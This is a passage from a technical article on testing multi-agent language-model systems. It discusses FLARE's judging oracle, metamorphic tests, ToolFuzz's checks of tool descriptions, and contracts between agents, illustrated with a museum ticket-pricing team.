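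Running FLARE's two judging agents on the baselines' logs would separate the effect of the search from that of the oracle. If LLM-Fuzzer's logs also contained about 50 functional failures, FLARE's advantage would come mainly from its oracle. Running each program unchanged for the same amount of time and judging those logs too would be even more informative, because it would show whether varying the settings finds more failures than running the program repeatedly. Hui and colleagues report neither comparison.

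When Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4.1 as the model behind FLARE, the number of functional failures found rose from 56 to 67, while inter-agent coverage fell from 96.9 to 90.6 percent and intra-agent coverage from 91.4 to 81.6 percent. The replacement affected the specifications, coverage measurements and judging at once, so the experiment can't isolate the judges' contribution. Still, finding more failures with less coverage suggests that the count depends heavily on the oracle.

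Hui and colleagues attribute the higher count to Gemini's better reasoning. It could also come from more false alarms. The researchers reviewed the specifications by hand, but the paper reports no human check of the failures under either model. Only the judge agent reviewed them, and it shares the failure agent's inputs and much of its prompt, so it may well repeat that agent's mistakes. The precision of FLARE's reports is therefore unknown.

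The paper also doesn't report which failures came from tests with the original settings, so it is unclear how many depend on FLARE's changes to the model or temperature. A developer can check whether a particular failure does by rerunning the test several times with the original settings. A failure that appears only with another model still matters if the developer plans to switch to that model.

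### Metamorphic tests

FLARE needs a specification because nobody has written down the correct result of each test. Metamorphic testing doesn't need those results because it compares several runs. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

Suppose the web agent in the museum team always reads the first column of prices, which contains the weekday ones. The team therefore answers $50 for two adults and one child on a Sunday. The tester doesn't know that the correct answer is $62, and tries three related requests:

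| Related request | Expected result | Team's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in different words | The same total | $50 | Pass |
| Four adults and two children | Twice the total | $100 | Pass |
| The same visitors on a Tuesday | A different total | $50 | Fail |

Only the last request exposes the defect. These tests still require some knowledge of the subject, because the tester has to know that prices depend on the day and, for the second request, has to assume there is no group discount.

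The traces of the two runs can also help locate the defect. The planner correctly requests Sunday prices in one run and Tuesday prices in the other, but the web agent returns the same prices both times. The developer can therefore look for the defect in the web agent's prompt, search tool or model rather than in the planner or the calculator.

Researchers have mostly applied this idea to single agents. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven changes that should leave the answer the same, such as rephrasing a problem or reordering independent facts, and one that should alter it. For the first seven, the requirement is

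*M*(*p*) ≡ *M*(τ(*p*))

where *M* is the agent, *p* the problem, τ the change and ≡ means that the two solutions are equivalent in meaning. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the state in which an agent leaves its environment instead of the text it produces. An agent that books a flight and a hotel may do so in either order, for example, but rewording the request should not change which bookings exist at the end.

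The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) includes several multi-agent systems, but in some of these, such as AutoMT, which writes tests for self-driving cars, the agents do the testing. A developer testing a team of agents could start with its speaking order. If the order of agents in a list shouldn't matter, shuffling the list shouldn't change the answer. FLARE already shuffles the initial order of some teams, but it checks each run against the specification and doesn't compare results across runs.

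Randomness makes single comparisons unreliable. If a multi-agent system answers correctly in 90 percent of runs and never gives the same wrong answer twice, two runs of an identical request will disagree 19 percent of the time. Disagreements between two wordings of a request are evidence of a defect only if they occur more often than that.

### ToolFuzz and tool descriptions

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) uses related requests to find defects in the descriptions that explain to an agent how to use its tools. In one example, an agent with a map search tool gets ten results when asked for a supermarket near San Jose, but none when asked for a grocery store, a food market or a grocery market there. The tool's description doesn't specify which words the tool recognizes.

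ToolFuzz flags a set of similar requests only if the agent's tool calls differ across the set, the tool's results also differ, and a language model rates the agent's answer as too far from the expected answer. The expected answer is the most common one that a model gives to the same requests without the tool.

The researchers tested 32 public tools from the LangChain framework and some they had built themselves. ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 622 as real errors. The other 534, or 46 percent, were false alarms despite three checks. Prompting GPT-4o to write and judge tests did much worse: 11 of its 124 reports were real errors, or 15 of 178 when it also saw the tool's code.

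These results are a reason for caution about FLARE, because nobody is known to have checked its reports. If its false-alarm rate were also 46 percent, only about 30 of the 56 functional failures it reported would be real. FLARE works differently and its rate may be much lower, but agreement between two language models that a failure occurred isn't enough to show that the rate is lower.

ToolFuzz has a separate method for finding crashes. It generates inputs that crash the tool directly, such as an address of more than 100 characters, then has a language model write a natural request that would lead the agent to use such an input. This method found 41 different errors with 3,297 requests. The two prompting methods found 38 and 42 errors with 28,824 and 20,440 requests, so the main gain was needing fewer requests.

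Some of the reports clearly showed a defect that an edit could fix. For example, an agent with a tool for PubMed, a database of medical papers, was asked for cancer research from 2020 but returned a paper from 2024. PubMed needs dates in a special format, which the tool's description didn't mention. After Milev and colleagues added the format to the description, the agent wrote a correct query and found a paper from 2020.

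They also had a language model rewrite tool descriptions automatically, with and without the failed requests, and measured how many tasks a GPT-4o-mini agent then completed:

| Tasks completed (percent) | Original description | Rewritten from the description alone | Rewritten from the description and code | Rewritten with failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tool | 21.5 | 25.4 | 19.7 | 30.4 |
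| File management tools | 22.2 | 30.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 |
| GitHub tools | 62.6 | 64.5 | – | 68.8 |

The failed requests helped most with the terminal tool. For the file management tools, most of the improvement came from rewriting the description, and using the failed requests scored only about 1.5 points higher than the best rewrite without them. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks, so its gain of about six points corresponds to at most three tasks and could be due to chance.

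Each of these tests used a single agent. In a multi-agent system, a developer could use the same method to test the agent descriptions that an orchestrator reads, by sending the orchestrator several versions of one request and checking whether it picks the same agent each time.

### Contracts between agents

A contract states what one part of a program must supply to another and what it can expect in return. For the museum team, a contract on the web agent's report might require:

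1. an adult price and a child price, both positive numbers
2. the day to which the prices apply, which must match the day in the request
3. the line of the web page that contains the prices.

If the web agent reports $20 and $10 without naming a day, ordinary code can reject the message before the planner uses it. If the agent labels the weekday prices as Sunday prices, the message passes the first two rules. To catch this mistake, a check must compare the prices with the quoted line. Code can do this if the page has a regular layout.

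A developer can test both sides of a contract without running the whole team. One test gives the web agent a saved copy of the page and checks its report against the rules. Another gives the planner a report with no day and checks that it requests the missing day instead of passing the prices on. If both tests fail, the developer knows that the sender and the receiver each have a weakness, whereas a test of the complete team would show only a wrong total.

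Rules about the form of a message are the easiest to check. Hui and colleagues report 16 tool failures, four of which were calls whose arguments didn't fit the tool's specification. Code could detect most such calls without a language model. Rules about values are harder to write but probably more useful, since agents in the AgentCheck experiments handled failing tools much better than plausible but wrong data.

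Some contracts concern the order of events. In *Agentproof*, a developer can write a rule such as "a person must approve a payment before any agent makes it". The program turns the rule into a small state machine, which starts in a state where payment is forbidden and moves to one where it is allowed once a person approves it. The program can combine this machine with the workflow graph to search every path for violations, or use it to monitor a live run. The search needs no test inputs, but it depends on the graph containing every route the agents can take.

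A static checker can also test whether the contracts fit together. *Lean4Agent* (2026) records what each step of a workflow requires and what it guarantees, then verifies that earlier steps provide everything the later ones need. If the museum's calculator needs prices for the day of the visit and the web agent's contract specifies only "prices", the check fails before the program runs. The method assumes that a model always fulfills its contract when it has the right inputs. It would therefore accept a web agent whose contract specifies Sunday prices but which reads the wrong column. Only a test or a check during the run can catch that error.

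Automated testing of tool calls doesn't yet cover systems in which one agent's result becomes another's input. *ToFu* (2026), a fuzzer for tools, tests one call at a time and leaves multi-agent programs and sequences of dependent calls to future work. An automated tester for these systems would have to generate the messages between agents as well as the tool inputs, and track what earlier calls changed. Until such tools exist, developers will have to write these tests by hand, and messages that carry prices, dates or file names between agents are a sensible place to start.
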